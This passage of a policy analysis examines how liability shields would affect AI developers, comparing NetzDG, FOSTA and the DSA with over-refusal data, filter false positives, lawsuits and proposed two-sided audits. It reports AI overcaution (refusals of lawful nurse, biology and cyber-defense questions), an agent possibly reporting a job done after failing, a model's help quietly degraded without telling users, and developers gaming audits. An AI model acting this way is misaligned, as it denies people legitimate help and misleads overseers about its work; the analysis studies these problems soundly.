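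A stronger test would have compared deletions in Germany before and after 2018 with those in a similar country, but it is too late to collect the missing data. Researchers could still check whether German deletions fell after August 2023, when, according to Google's *Removals under the Network Enforcement Law*, the EU's Digital Services Act took precedence over NetzDG for YouTube. But the new law imposes its own duties, so even a clear fall would be hard to interpret.

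Counts of deleted comments also don't include anything people decided not to post. Senior politicians in Germany's liberal party, the FDP, said they were avoiding some posts because of NetzDG, and the party sued in November 2018. Some experts thought the suit was unlikely to succeed because the party had not produced specific examples.

### What FOSTA changed

Congress passed FOSTA, the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, in 2018. The law withdrew part of Section 230's immunity, allowing victims to bring some sex-trafficking claims against websites and states to prosecute websites for certain prostitution and trafficking offenses. It also created a federal crime of running a website with intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. The maximum sentence is 25 years if the site promotes the prostitution of five or more people, or if its operator recklessly disregards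 the fact that it is contributing to sex trafficking.

FOSTA moved websites from near-full immunity toward ordinary liability and did not let them regain immunity by taking specified precautions. A diligence-conditioned shield would probably move an American AI developer the other way, toward immunity. FOSTA is therefore better evidence of what companies do when they lose an immunity than of what they would do to keep one.

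In March 2018, before the president had signed FOSTA, Craigslist closed its entire American personals section and blamed the bill, although many of the ads came from people who only wanted a date. It also closed its therapeutic services section, where a licensed massage therapist who later joined a lawsuit against FOSTA had been advertising. Reddit banned several forums about escorts and paid dating at about the same time.

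Many sites that specialized in commercial sex also shut down or suspended their American operations, and others moved abroad, mainly to Europe, according to *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. But federal authorities had seized Backpage, by far the largest of these sites, on April 6, five days before FOSTA became law. GAO concluded that nobody could attribute the changes to one event or the other.

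Craigslist's decision is clearer evidence because it came before the seizure, but a company may close a section without any change in the law. Craigslist had already removed its "adult" section in 2010 under pressure from 17 state attorneys general, while Section 230 still protected it. Buyers and sellers then moved to Backpage.

### A law that prosecutors rarely used

Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate by new GAO* (2021) reports that FOSTA's supporters had said it would help law enforcement pursue websites used for sex trafficking. By March 2021, prosecutors had brought one case for the aggravated form of the new crime, against the owner of CityXGuide. One person had sued for $26 million in damages under the same part of the law, and a court had dismissed the suit. In an earlier case, the judge acquitted the defendant of the basic form of the crime.

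Justice Department officials told GAO that FOSTA was still new and that racketeering and money laundering charges, which prosecutors had used against Backpage's operators, had worked well. Gretta Goodwin, the GAO official responsible for the report, told Filter's *Federal Watchdog* that three years might be too soon to conclude that FOSTA was of little use.

FOSTA could have had a large effect despite the small number of cases. A website's managers may close a section for fear of a case that never comes, particularly if it could bankrupt the company or put them in prison. However, GAO's count can't show whether cases were few because the law frightened offenders away or because prosecutors didn't need it.

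The move abroad also made investigations harder. The FBI found that its ability to identify victims and traffickers fell significantly after the seizure of Backpage, which had generally responded to legal requests for information. Foreign sites were less familiar and often less cooperative. Overcautious AI developers could cause a similar shift if people they refused switched to a model with weaker safeguards and no monitoring.

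FOSTA may have harmed people who sold sex the most. Brookings' *The politics of Section 230 reform* cites studies suggesting that the law probably put sex workers at greater risk, because some lost the websites they used to find clients and had to work on the street. This effect is plausible, but Backpage was also seized in the spring of 2018, so asking people who lost work then about their experiences can't easily separate the effects of the law from those of the seizure.

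Courts later interpreted FOSTA more narrowly than many companies had feared. In *Doe v. Reddit* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that victims can use FOSTA's exception to Section 230 only if the website's own conduct amounted to sex trafficking, for instance by knowingly benefiting from taking part in a trafficking venture. In *Woodhull Freedom Foundation v. United States* (2023), the D.C. Circuit read the crime FOSTA created as covering people who aid and abet prostitution, but not those who argue for legalizing it or give sex workers general safety advice.

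These rulings came more than four years after Craigslist closed its personals, and an AI developer under a vague new liability rule could face a similar wait.

### Removing one item or closing a whole service

Deleting a post under NetzDG leaves the rest of the discussion up, but closing an ad section in response to FOSTA removes every lawful ad in it. If 95% of the ads in a closed section are lawful, the wrongful share of removals is 95%, and the false-positive rate, meaning the share of lawful ads removed, is 100%. Even on German YouTube, where NetzDG applied, the false-positive rate was only about 11%.

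A platform deletes a post if the legal risk it avoids is worth more than the post, but it closes a whole section if the legal risk that remains after moderation is greater than the section's profit. Consider a hypothetical section that earns $2 million a year, costs $500,000 a year to moderate, and could expose the company to a $100 million judgment. If the annual chance of that judgment is 1%, the section is still worth $500,000 a year. If the chance is 2%, the section loses $500,000 a year, and the company will close it. A small increase in risk can therefore remove all of the section's lawful ads at once.

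Craigslist's personal ads were free to post, so closing the section cost it little direct revenue. Specialist sites can't drop their main business as easily, which helps explain why some moved abroad.

For AI developers, deleting a post is like refusing one prompt. The nurse who asks about an opioid might still get an answer by rephrasing the question, and researchers can measure such refusals with test prompts. Closing a section is more like training a chatbot to avoid all questions about drug doses, canceling a product for hospitals or keeping a model out of a state. A general chatbot might give up dosing questions as readily as Craigslist gave up personals. A company that sells only dosing software would have much more reason to keep answering and pay for better safeguards.

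The Future of Free Speech could not count the comments that people might have posted on Swedish channels with closed comment sections. Similarly, test prompts wouldn't reveal the questions nurses would have asked a canceled product.

A liability shield could make such cancellations less likely even if it increased refusals. The decision to keep a product depends on the total damages the developer expects to pay, unlike the decision to refuse one more question. In the example with a 2% risk, the company expects to pay $2 million a year. A shield that failed 5% of the time would reduce that to $100,000, and the section would earn $1.4 million a year before the cost of meeting the shield's conditions. An AI developer in that position might keep selling its product to hospitals but make the model stricter to protect the shield, so nurses would still have the product but get more refusals.

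## How often AI models refuse lawful requests, and how developers react to lawsuits

In Anthropic's September 2026 tests, its newest Claude models refused fewer than 2% of harmless questions on sensitive subjects, and the best of them refused almost none. But those tests left out the separate filters that Anthropic puts around some models. Outsiders who tested with the filters on found far more blocked requests, especially in biology and cybersecurity. Developers have also restricted their chatbots after lawsuits and legal threats. At least one restriction, a block on certain people's names, stopped plainly lawful answers. Others may have protected children.

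### Trained refusals and separate filters

A chatbot may refuse the nurse's question about opioids because the developer trained the model to decline such questions, or because a separate filter blocked the question or the answer. OpenAI uses both methods with its GPT-6 Astra model and also looks for misuse afterward.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) illustrates how a model's training and its filters can block requests independently. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI, tested several versions of an OpenAI model before its release. With the biology filters off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. With the full safeguards on, every version refused them. After SecureBio reported the gap, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused all of these requests even without the filters. Users of the finished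 product would have noticed no difference on these requests. But if the extra training also made the model refuse related lawful questions, it would keep refusing them even if OpenAI later loosened the filters.

Anthropic relies heavily on filters for its strongest models. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but anyone can use Fable, while only vetted users get Mythos, which has looser filters. According to the *System Card* (2026), the safety report Anthropic published with them, a small program reads Fable's internal activity in every conversation and flags anything that seems related to cybersecurity. A second language model then examines the flagged conversations, and the two results together determine whether to block. When Fable is blocked, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most of Anthropic's products, so the user gets a weaker answer rather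 than a refusal. Fable 5.2, released in November, keeps the same division between a filtered model for everyone and verified access for professionals, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

A filter of this type typically gives each conversation a score, and the developer decides how high the score must be before it acts. A lower cutoff stops more poisoners but also more nurses. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, report the results at one cutoff for a tool that has Claude rate the safety of each conversation after it responds. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the tool caught 78% of the potentially harmful conversations and 94% of the high-priority ones. (A stronger classifier decided which conversations were potentially harmful, so the figures really measure agreement between two programs.)

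Suppose a developer used such a tool to block answers, and 1,000 of every million conversations were harmful. The tool would block 780 harmful conversations and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 93% of its blocks would be mistakes. To catch more of the other 220 harmful conversations, the developer would have to lower the cutoff and block even more harmless ones. A developer that feared lawsuits only over the worst misuse could raise the cutoff instead, because the tool is better at spotting serious cases.

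### What developers' own tests find

Researchers first measured over-refusal with harmless questions that sound dangerous. XSTest, a set of 250 such questions that Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, includes one about how to "kill" a Python process, meaning to stop a running program. Llama 2, then Meta's main model, refused 38% of the questions outright when run with Meta's default instructions.

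Such crude mistakes are now rare. Anthropic tests its models on harmful and harmless prompts about 16 sensitive policy areas in seven languages. The table compares the two kinds of error on the API, where software companies connect to the model without added instructions, and on claude.ai, where Anthropic adds its own safety instructions.

| | Harmful prompts answered harmfully, API | Same, claude.ai | Harmless prompts refused, API | Same, claude.ai |
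|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |

The safety instructions made every model more careful, but also made it refuse more harmless prompts. However, models that refused more did not reliably answer more safely. On claude.ai, Sonnet 5 refused more than four times as many harmless prompts as Fable 5.1 and still gave more harmful answers. Sonnet is the less capable model, and a model that understands requests better may make fewer mistakes of both kinds. The 32-model comparison, in which safer models also refused more harmless requests, may therefore be a poor guide to the newest models.

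These refusal rates depend on Anthropic's own judgment of which prompts were harmless. They also include only cases where the model declined to engage, so a vague or diluted answer would not appear in them.

The test for harmful answers could also encourage over-refusal if a certifier adopted it. Anthropic's grading is deliberately strict. In one scenario, Fable 5.1 declined to give an injection dose but then described how to make the injection safer. Answers like this were penalized for their procedural detail, although many of them discouraged drug use. A nurse at a drug clinic might give similar advice. A developer whose liability shield depended on this score could improve the score by training its model to say less.

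The trade-off between refusing legitimate requests and helping with malicious ones is easier to see in security work. Anthropic reported in June that Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, that model helped with harmless and "dual-use" security tasks (those useful to both attackers and defenders) more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often.

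OpenAI reports in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than earlier models while refusing fewer harmless ones and adding fewer judgmental caveats. But OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. A security researcher flagged by mistake could get many more refusals than the average user.

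### What outsiders found with the filters on

When Anthropic tested Fable 5 on the API without filters, the model refused 0.01% of harmless prompts. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes very different results from two outside testing companies that used the filtered product. Artificial Analysis found that about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions, went to Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

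Neither result is a false-positive rate for everyday use, because benchmarks contain unusually technical questions and Anthropic may have meant to block some of them. Still, a biologist who chose Fable 5 because of the 0.01% figure would have been badly misled.

The filters can also interrupt work on other subjects. The software blogger paddo (2026) noticed in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks. Anthropic attributed the gap to its cybersecurity filters, although the tasks had no cybersecurity content. The filters probably interrupted more than 5.1% of the tasks, since Opus 4.8 took over the interrupted tasks and would have completed some of them.

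Anthropic tightened Fable 5's safeguards after a government order rather than a lawsuit. It suspended access to the model on June 12, 2026 because of a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*. By July 1 the model was back with a new filter. In more than 99% of cases, the filter blocked the technique that had prompted the controls, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

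Five weeks later, Anthropic loosened a different filter, cutting Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). If all the blocks it removed were mistakes, then at least about 85% of the old biology blocks were mistakes. The share could be lower if Anthropic also accepted a little more risk. The filter still blocks dual-use work in virology and toxicology, and a nurse's question about a lethal opioid dose is uncomfortably close to toxicology.

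Anthropic kept a "wider safety margin" in cybersecurity for Fable 5.1 because the model is more capable, and it acknowledges that the filter will block some harmless uses. The filter blocks much less defensive coding than Fable 5's did, but more than Opus 5's. Anthropic now lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities, which mostly helps the people who wrote it. It blocks the same search in compiled programs, where attackers have more to gain, though it accepts that some people have innocent reasons for it.

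The outside tests of these safeguards mainly reward caution. Gray Swan, an AI security company, had an automated attacker try to get information from Fable 5.1 on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. The attacker got useful information on only two, both dual-use. Anthropic presents this as evidence of robustness, which it clearly is for the harmful questions. But defenders may need answers to some of the other 98 dual-use questions, and a certifier that looked only at this test would count all 98 as successes.

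### Refusals in a cyber-defense contest

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) avoided having to decide which questions were legitimate by collecting 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. They tested older models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3) and used software to search the responses for typical refusal phrases, including some that suggest an evasive answer.

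| Prompts | Refused |
|---|---:|
| All | 12.2% |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama 3.3 | 6.6% |
| With a security-sensitive word | 30.5% |
| Without one | 11.2% |
| With a sign of authorization | 21.8% |
| Without one | 11.6% |
| About securing a system's settings | 43.8% |
| About analyzing malware | 34.3% |
| About assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| About responding to an incident | 18.9% |
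| About analyzing logs | 0% |

Every prompt came from an authorized contest, so these are false-positive rates. Some of the refusals are understandable, though. One student, who wanted to train competitors, asked Llama for a program that would try default passwords on every web application in a network, and the model could not check that the contest existed.

The models refused prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as other prompts. But the rates imply that only about 120 prompts contained any of the 11 words on the study's list, and that those prompts account for fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals. Campbell and colleagues also tried to predict which prompts the models would refuse. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, predictions based on a prompt's overall meaning scored 0.83, while those based only on the listed words and signs of authorization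 scored 0.57. The researchers conclude that the models refused whatever was close in meaning to a harmful request.

Models refused students more often when they mentioned the contest or said they were on the "blue team", the defending side. When the researchers removed these statements and kept the technical content, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The models may have learned to associate such claims with trickery because attackers often lie about being authorized. The comparison used roughly 130 prompts, so the rewording turned only about 11 refusals into answers. The most striking figure, a 50% refusal rate for prompts with both a sensitive word and a sign of authorization, seems to come from about ten prompts.

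Telling one of these models about their job might not have helped a nurse. Newer models may be more trusting. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorization it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5, which helps honest nurses but also people who lie about their jobs in order to poison someone.

The study's main weakness is the software that counted refusals. It treated phrases such as "could be used for" and "potentially malicious" as signs of refusal, although both could easily appear in a helpful explanation of malware. This may have inflated the refusal rates, especially for malware questions and sensitive words. When three of the researchers read 200 responses, they counted 35% as refusals, while the software counted 50%.

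Campbell and colleagues therefore call their rates upper bounds, but the overall rate may be about right. The software and the readers agreed on 80% of the responses, which implies that the software wrongly flagged 35 responses and missed 5 real refusals. Apparent refusals were much more common in the sample than in the full set, so each missed refusal represents more responses in the full set than each wrongly flagged one. If the software made errors at the same rates throughout, there were about 190 real refusals among the 291 it counted and about 105 among the rest, for a total of about 295. The comparisons between types of prompt are less reliable.

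Campbell and colleagues worry more about refusals that affect AI agents defending a network on their own than about those that affect students, who can reword their questions. An agent might fail to get help and still report that the job was done.

### Names that ChatGPT would not write

These figures cannot show how lawsuits affect refusals, because the researchers did not compare models under different legal rules. A few episodes offer some evidence, but all of them occurred under ordinary liability.

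In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". It did the same for Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had gone to prison for bribery. He had actually helped expose the bribery. Turley, an American law professor, had complained publicly that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment allegation.

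Ars Technica reported in December 2024 that the names caused no problems for people using OpenAI's models through the API, so the cause was evidently a filter on ChatGPT and not the models' training.

This was over-refusal. OpenAI needed to stop a few false accusations, but the filter also blocked true statements and affected everyone with the same name. A teacher with a pupil called David Faber could not have used ChatGPT to write the class list. OpenAI's response resembles that of the Indian search engine that dropped whole websites after a complaint about a few pages. The filter cost OpenAI almost nothing, since very few people would cancel a subscription over one name.

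Defamation explains only some of the names. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and the company soon fixed the error. Scorza was a member of Italy's data protection authority, and European privacy law lets people object to the use of their personal data. Zittrain and Faber had made no publicly known legal threat.

### Character.AI and users under 18

The mother in *Garcia* sued the company behind Character.AI in October 2024, and other families followed. That December the company announced a separate, stricter model for teenagers. On October 29, 2025, it said it would end open-ended chat with its characters for everyone under 18 by November 25, and limit them to two hours of chat a day until then. Teenagers could still use the characters to make videos and stories.

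Besides the lawsuits, the company faced pressure from regulators and lawmakers. The Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, and California had enacted a law on them in October. The day before the announcement, two senators had introduced a bill to ban such chatbots for minors. The company cited recent news reports and questions from regulators. No court had found it liable, and it agreed to settle with the families in January 2026.

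The company ended every lawful conversation in the category, however harmless, much as Craigslist closed its whole personals section instead of deleting individual posts. By the company's account, minors made up less than 10% of its users, so it lost less than a company that depended on teenagers would have.

It is harder to say whether the ban was wrong. Even if the conversations were lawful, many parents and doctors would say a 14-year-old should not have an AI companion. An adult whom the company mistook for a 17-year-old would have a much clearer complaint.

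### OpenAI after the suicide and violence suits

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged the suicide and discussed methods. OpenAI publicly described its safeguards the same day and acknowledged that they could become less reliable in long conversations.

On September 16, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would not discuss suicide with teenagers, even for creative writing. OpenAI would also estimate users' ages and treat them as minors when in doubt, openly accepting that this would restrict some adults by mistake. It introduced parental controls on September 29.

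Four weeks later Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution over mental health, and that this had made it less useful to many people without such problems. He promised to relax the restrictions in most cases. This is unusually direct evidence that a developer restricted too much, since companies rarely admit it.

It is weaker evidence that the lawsuit was the reason. In October OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its more than 800 million weekly users, or over a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That was reason enough to act without a lawsuit. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry covered OpenAI too, and Altman made his announcement on the day Adam Raine's father testified at a Senate hearing.

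Suits over violence followed, including one in December 2025 from the estate of a Connecticut woman whose son had killed her, and the Florida suit over the university shooting. Some of OpenAI's later changes look more precise. By September 2026, it had a safeguard that combines warning signs from separate conversations, and it reported that Astra was better at recognizing violent or suicidal intent that isn't clear from any single message. If this works well, ChatGPT can respond to the dangerous user without avoiding the subject with everyone else. OpenAI sets broader limits for teenagers, citing the greater risks to them, on sexual content, eating disorders, emotional reliance and age-restricted goods.

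A model can be careful about suicide without refusing to discuss it. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 refused 0.45% of harmless prompts about suicide and self-harm, and in 94% of longer test conversations it responded appropriately throughout.

Before the Raine suit, commercial pressure may have pushed OpenAI toward refusing too little. In an amended complaint in October 2025, the family alleged that the company had earlier weakened its rules on self-harm to keep users engaged.

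These episodes are also a biased sample of how developers respond to legal pressure, because reporters cover a developer that restricts its chatbot after a suit but usually not one that receives a complaint and changes nothing.

### Why developers may resist more than hosts do

When a chatbot refuses a question, the developer turns away its own customer, whereas a host can often remove a post without losing anyone who pays. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) presents the model partly as a response to customers' feedback about safeguards and complaints about price. Business customers pay by the amount of text the model reads and writes, so Anthropic can lose revenue each time the model refuses a task. Handing the task to Opus 4.8 reduces the loss, since Anthropic can still charge for an answer. It may also make Anthropic less worried about false positives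 than it would be if the model refused outright.

Developers also say publicly that needless refusals are a fault. OpenAI's overview of Astra lists fewer unnecessary refusals as a safety improvement. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude treats an unhelpful answer as a real drawback, not a safe default. Such statements are easy to make, and both companies have an interest in sounding helpful. The 85% cut in biology blocks is better evidence, because a company that cared only about legal risk would have had little reason to make it.

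Chatbot users can also switch to a rival more easily than people whose videos YouTube removes, who cannot easily take their audience to another site. The nurse can paste the question into another chatbot in seconds, or use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In the contest, the open-weight Llama refused about a third as often as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But a hospital may need months to approve a different product.

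The poisoner can switch models as easily as the nurse can, so a refusal may prevent less harm than it seems to. The developer probably still has a legal reason to refuse, because the refusal protects it from a lawsuit even if the poisoner gets the answer from another developer's model.

Hosts covered by section 512 mostly wait for complaints, but an AI developer has to decide on each request without anyone identifying a victim or a copyrighted film. The developer therefore avoids the large volume of automated complaints that Google receives. ChatGPT's blocking of certain names suggests that a developer may handle the complaints it does receive as clumsily as many hosts have.

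Refusals are also much easier for outsiders to study than removals. Campbell and colleagues needed only a set of prompts and access to the models, while the French regulator Arcom could not get Meta or Pinterest to let it test their filters. Researchers could send the same lawful prompts to a model before and after a shield took effect, although they would have to separate the law's effect from ordinary changes between versions.

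Such tests would miss answers that a developer had quietly made worse. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, pointed to a passage in Fable 5's system card about requests for help building advanced AI models. At first, Anthropic limited Claude's usefulness for this work without telling the user. Someone counting refusals would have recorded these responses as answers. A developer that wanted a cautious record for a court and a low refusal rate for its customers could treat dosing questions the same way. Researchers would notice only if they had nurses or pharmacists grade the answers.

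## Alternative designs compared

Under a two-sided standard, a developer would have to show that its model answers lawful requests as well as refuses harmful ones. This would require counting wrongful refusals, which none of the AI shields proposed so far would require. Most of the other designs reduce over-refusal only indirectly, by making the shield harder to lose or by reducing the consequences of losing it.

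### Judging steps or results

The RISE Act and SB 3444 mostly use process conditions, which require developers to take steps such as testing and publishing. A judge can easily check these conditions, and they create little pressure to refuse, but a developer can meet them by publishing an honest account of a careless safety program.

An outcome condition depends on whether harmful material got through, which gives the developer a stronger reason both to prevent harm and to refuse. In Fiala and Husovec's experiment, hosts that could lose their earnings over unlawful material removed more than half of the lawful material. Outcomes are also a poor measure of one company's care, since a careless developer may go years without a serious incident.

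In *Design Principles for Intermediary Liability Laws*, Van Hoboken and Keller (2019) report that platforms and free-speech advocates typically prefer rules that specify steps over a "reasonableness" test, because such rules are more predictable. They also warn that a badly designed process rule can cause over-removal if platforms respond by honoring every complaint. Section 512 mostly specifies steps, yet hosts removed a lot of material they had doubts about. Whether a required step would push an AI developer toward refusals therefore depends mainly on whether the step is itself a kind of blocking, as installing a strict filter would be and publishing test results would not.

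An outcome condition can also tolerate some mistakes. Van Hoboken and Keller compare this to food safety rules that allow a few insect parts per million because removing the last ones would cost too much. NetzDG tolerated isolated mistakes by fining only systematic failures, but its complaint figures can't show whether that prevented over-removal.

### Reducing what the developer can lose

In the earlier example of a developer that barely passed a certifier's test, one more percentage point of refusals saved it $10.4 million, compared with $2 million under ordinary liability.

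If the law capped damages at a quarter of the usual amount for a developer that failed the test, the saving would fall to $2.6 million, still more than under ordinary liability. The shield would reduce the pressure to refuse only if the cap cut damages to less than a fifth of the usual amount. At that level, the developer would have much less reason to pass the test, and victims would recover very little.

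A sliding scale would avoid the sudden loss. Suppose a developer keeps full protection if it gives harmful answers to at most 5% of an auditor's hostile questions, and loses a fifth of that protection for each percentage point above 5%. A developer at 5.5% would pay a tenth of the damages, and one at 10% would pay all of them. But companies may take too little care when small failures cost them so little, as in Calfee and Craswell's analysis. The scale also relies heavily on accurate measurement. For a developer near the 5% limit, a test of 1,000 questions has a margin of error of about 1.4 points, enough to change its share by more than a quarter of the total damages.

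Caps on very large awards may have no effect. Lawfare points out that no AI company could pay for a disaster on the scale of Hurricane Katrina, which caused an estimated $125 billion in damage. A developer can't pay more than it has, so a $50 billion cap would not reduce what a company worth $20 billion would pay.

A rebuttable presumption also softens the loss, because the court weighs all the evidence instead of relying on a single score. But the parties can't check compliance until after the harm, with expert witnesses on both sides. A presumption that is easy to overturn also removes little of the ordinary pressure to refuse, as the 2025 amendment to SB 813 illustrated. The law could instead presume that the developer was at fault. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, recommended that courts presume negligence when certain advanced systems cause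 harm. A developer that had to prove it took care would want a record of caution, and refusals are easy to document.

### Covering only some sizes of harm

SB 3444 would have shielded developers only from liability for disasters, which would have left refusals of drug-dose questions roughly unchanged while weakening the incentive to prevent the worst harms. Ball's capped version, which protects the developer below a damage threshold, should reduce everyday refusals much more but leave the families of individual victims somewhat worse off. Courts can count deaths more easily than they can judge whether a safety program was adequate, but none of the platform laws described earlier makes immunity depend on the size of the harm, so neither approach has been tried.

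### Keeping immunity separate from safety duties

The EU's Digital Services Act separates immunity from safety duties. A host is immune from liability for an illegal post until it learns of the post, and stays immune if it then acts promptly. Regulators can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching the act's safety duties, but a breach does not automatically make the platform liable for what its users post.

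On paper, the duties cover both kinds of error. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess how their services spread illegal content and affect fundamental rights, including free expression. Independent auditors review their compliance every year. All but the smallest platforms must also report the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation.

An AI law could copy this by giving developers immunity for users' misuse and fining them separately for poor testing or excessive refusals. Suppose the fine for poor safety is $50 million, and raising the refusal rate by one percentage point lowers the chance of paying it by one percentage point. The extra refusals would save the developer an expected $0.5 million, compared with $1.6 million in the earlier example, where the same change in odds protected a whole shield.

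The result would depend on what the regulator chose to punish, and NetzDG's guidelines on fines were one-sided. The first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned X's paid checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to its data, not either error.

Separating the duties from the immunity also doesn't remove the pressure from complaints. A sufficiently clear notice still gives a European host knowledge of an illegal post, so the host risks its immunity for that post if it ignores the notice.

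### A ceiling on each kind of error

Van Hoboken and Keller observe that people harmed by a post can sue to have it removed, while the person who wrote it can rarely sue to have it restored, so courts clarify the law mainly through claims for more removal. The law on AI developers is likely to develop the same way. Courts will hear about people harmed by a model's answer, such as the poisoned relative, but almost never about people refused one, such as the nurse, so their rulings will mostly concern answers that a model should not have given. A two-sided standard would require someone to examine refusals too.

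Suppose an auditor sends a model 10,000 lawful requests that sound dangerous, including questions like the nurse's, and 1,000 harmful ones. To keep its shield, the developer may refuse at most 2% of the lawful requests (200) and give harmful answers to at most 5% of the harmful ones (50). The table shows invented results for four versions of one model.

| Version of the model | Lawful requests refused | Harmful requests answered | Ceiling on harmful answers only | Both ceilings |
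|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Permissive | 60 | 120 | Fails | Fails |
| Balanced | 150 | 40 | Passes | Passes |
| Strict | 900 | 15 | Passes | Fails |
| Refuses everything | 10,000 | 0 | Passes | Fails |

With only the ceiling on harmful answers, a model that refused everything would earn the shield. With both ceilings, the strict version fails.

A weaker model might have no version that passes. If it has to refuse 4% of lawful requests to keep harmful answers below 5%, its developer must either improve the model or go without the shield. The standard is meant to force that choice, but it could favor the largest companies, whose models tend to be better at telling lawful requests from harmful ones.

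The auditor can test only a sample, so a model that meets both ceilings may still fail the audit through bad luck. The next table shows how the chance of this changes as the developer makes its model stricter. The first two columns give the model's true rates, which the auditor would find with an unlimited number of questions.

| Lawful requests refused | Harmful requests answered | Chance of failing on harmful answers | Chance of failing on refusals | Chance of losing the shield |
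|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5% | 4.5% | 20% | under 0.1% | 20% |
| 1.8% | 4.0% | 5% | 6% | 11% |
| 2.1% | 3.5% | under 1% | 74% | 75% |

Even with the second ceiling, the developer in the first row would gain by refusing somewhat more, but only up to about the level in the second row. Without that ceiling, each stricter version would make the developer's shield more secure.

The unequal sample sizes also favor refusals. To have a 95% chance of meeting the ceiling on harmful answers, the developer needs a true rate of about 4%, a fifth below the ceiling. To have the same chance of meeting the ceiling on refusals, it needs a true rate of just under 1.8%, about a tenth below that ceiling. Testing nearly 4,000 harmful requests instead of 1,000 would make the two margins roughly equal.

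An overall ceiling could still let a model refuse many lawful requests on one subject. If 500 of the lawful requests concern drug doses, the model could refuse 40% of them and stay within the limit of 200. The auditor could add a looser ceiling for each subject, perhaps 5%. Applying the 2% ceiling separately to 20 subjects with 500 requests each would be too strict, because a model with a true refusal rate of 2% in every subject would almost certainly exceed the ceiling in at least one by chance.

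Harmful answers also differ in seriousness, so legislators might want to limit them to 0.1% for questions about pathogens. An auditor would need to test about 3,000 such questions to be 95% confident that the true rate was below that limit, even if the model answered none of them. Somebody would also have to decide how many refusals of nurses' questions are justified to prevent one poisoning. Courts and developers already make that judgment, but they rarely put numbers on it.

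American developers might object that the government can't make their models answer. Van Hoboken and Keller think US law probably protects a platform's enforcement of its own rules as an editorial choice, and a developer could make a similar argument about refusals. A voluntary shield would be easier to defend than a direct order, because a developer that wanted a stricter model could decline the shield.

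No government has tried a two-sided standard for AI, and the evidence from platforms is indirect. Article 17 bans platforms from blocking lawful uploads, but breaking that ban doesn't affect their immunity. Their uneven response to it suggests that a developer's shield needs to depend on both ceilings, the one on harmful answers and the one on refusals. A ceiling on refusals alone could lead to more harmful answers. Similarly, hosts in Fiala and Husovec's experiment probably missed more unlawful material once they faced a penalty for wrongful removals.

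### How a developer could game the test

If the 10,000 test questions never changed, a developer could train its model to answer them and keep refusing nurses who worded theirs differently. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, using software that recognized emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. The questions therefore need to be secret and change between tests.

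Keeping the test questions secret is difficult because the auditor has to send them to the model. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can record every question. The auditor could use each question only once, or send the questions through ordinary paid accounts that the developer can't easily identify. It could publish the questions after using them, so that developers know roughly what to expect and outsiders can check that the test was fair. If the whole method were secret, developers would again have to guess what the law required.

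*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors choose their own measures and protect them against gaming. It also recommends that an audit's conclusions lapse when the system changes significantly, with automatic monitoring between full audits. Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter about five weeks after the model's return, so an annual refusal score could quickly have become outdated.

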